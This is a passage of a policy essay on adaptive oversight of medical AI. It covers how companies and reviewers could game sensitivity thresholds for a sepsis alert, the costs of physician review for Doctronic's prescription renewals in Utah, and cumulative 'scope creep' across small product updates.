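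A more serious worry is that people will try to stay within the threshold instead of reducing the risk. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 70%, so the alert catches 35 of 50 septic patients a month. If reviewers stop counting ten doubtful cases, eight of which the alert missed, it appears to catch 33 of 40, or more than 82%, and no trigger goes off. This can happen without anyone lying, since doctors disagree about doubtful cases anyway. A fixed definition of sepsis, reviewers who cannot see the alerts and an outside check of a random sample would make it much harder, but not impossible. A company that knows the limit is 15 percentage points also has little reason to fix a gap of 14.

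The company often holds the evidence that could cost it money. The hospital using the sepsis alert doesn't have to rely on the company, because it has the diagnoses and can do its own count. A service that patients use from home lacks this check. In Utah, the company's physicians produced the early results, and the public saw the figures for January to September only because journalists obtained them. Independent evaluators help if they receive the underlying records and follow up patients themselves. If they receive only the company's summaries, they still depend on the company for the evidence.

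Reviews also cost money, which affects how long companies will tolerate them. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends five minutes on each renewal, a check costs $12.50, three times what Doctronic charges the patient. Checking one renewal in ten would lower the average to $1.25 per renewal. A company that must have every renewal checked can hardly make a profit, so the body that decides when to loosen that requirement should not depend on the company for money or publicity. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* suggests sharing the cost among hospitals or including it in a subscription. That works for a product with many customers, but proper oversight of a cheap tool with few users may cost more than the tool is worth, in which case the tool should not be used.

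Adaptive oversight has no convincing solution for health systems that lack the staff to carry it out. A hospital can use test results from abroad and run a few simple checks, but it still needs someone with time to act on the warnings. Six deadlines would not make monitoring easier for the Tanzanian ethics office that called it nearly impossible. Infobae reports that participants from 105 countries at a forum of the World Health Organization's European office concluded that the main obstacle to responsible AI in health is weak institutions, not the technology. They thought a health system should sometimes delay or refuse a tool it cannot govern. This is sound advice when patients have a reasonable alternative. Adaptive oversight cannot resolve the choice when they have none, because refusing the tool may then lead to more deaths than using a poorly supervised alert.

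### Small changes that add up

A plan that judges changes one at a time can let through a large change that nobody has reviewed. Comparing each version with the original prevents small losses of sensitivity from accumulating, but only for things that somebody measures. Suppose the company changes the alert once a year:

1. The alert appears on doctors' phones as well as the nurses' screen.
2. It adds a suggested list of blood tests.
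3. It orders those tests automatically unless a doctor cancels them.
4. It adds a first dose of antibiotics to the automatic order.

Sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90% throughout. But in the first year a false alarm took a nurse a few minutes to deal with, and after the fourth change it can lead to a patient without sepsis getting an unnecessary drug. With 45 false alarms a month, that might happen dozens of times. The last change would probably attract a regulator's attention on its own, but the third might not, even though it turns advice into action.

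Numan, a company in the AI Airlock, makes a conversational system for people trying to lose weight. Workshop participants regarded general advice on diet and habits as a wellness service, but no longer did so once the product combined test results, a long-term memory of the user and personal interpretation within a clinical service. The MHRA concluded that features with little risk individually can create new risks together, and that companies should periodically review how those features interact.

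Something similar could happen in Utah. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious, and the company hopes to add medicines. The agreement does not require the count of 250 patients to restart after such changes. A company could therefore have physicians check a cautious version, then loosen it once they review only one renewal in ten. The Stanford researcher Michelle Mello, quoted in TechTarget, calls this risk "scope creep" and says that once a tool is in place, its vendor may make significant changes with less scrutiny than at the start.

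The best reply is to limit the cumulative change as well as each update. A full review might follow every fifth update, any removal of a human check, or two years without a review, whichever comes first. Reviewers would describe the current product as if it were new, without looking at the list of changes, and ask whether the original evidence covers it. For the alert, they would find that the trial tested software that warns nurses, but the product now starts treatment.

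This reply is only partly convincing. The limits of five updates and two years are arbitrary, and a company could bundle several changes into one update to postpone the review. The MHRA says more work is needed on what an effective review involves. A cumulative limit also brings back some of the expensive full reviews that adaptive oversight was meant to avoid, though fewer than a fixed annual schedule would.
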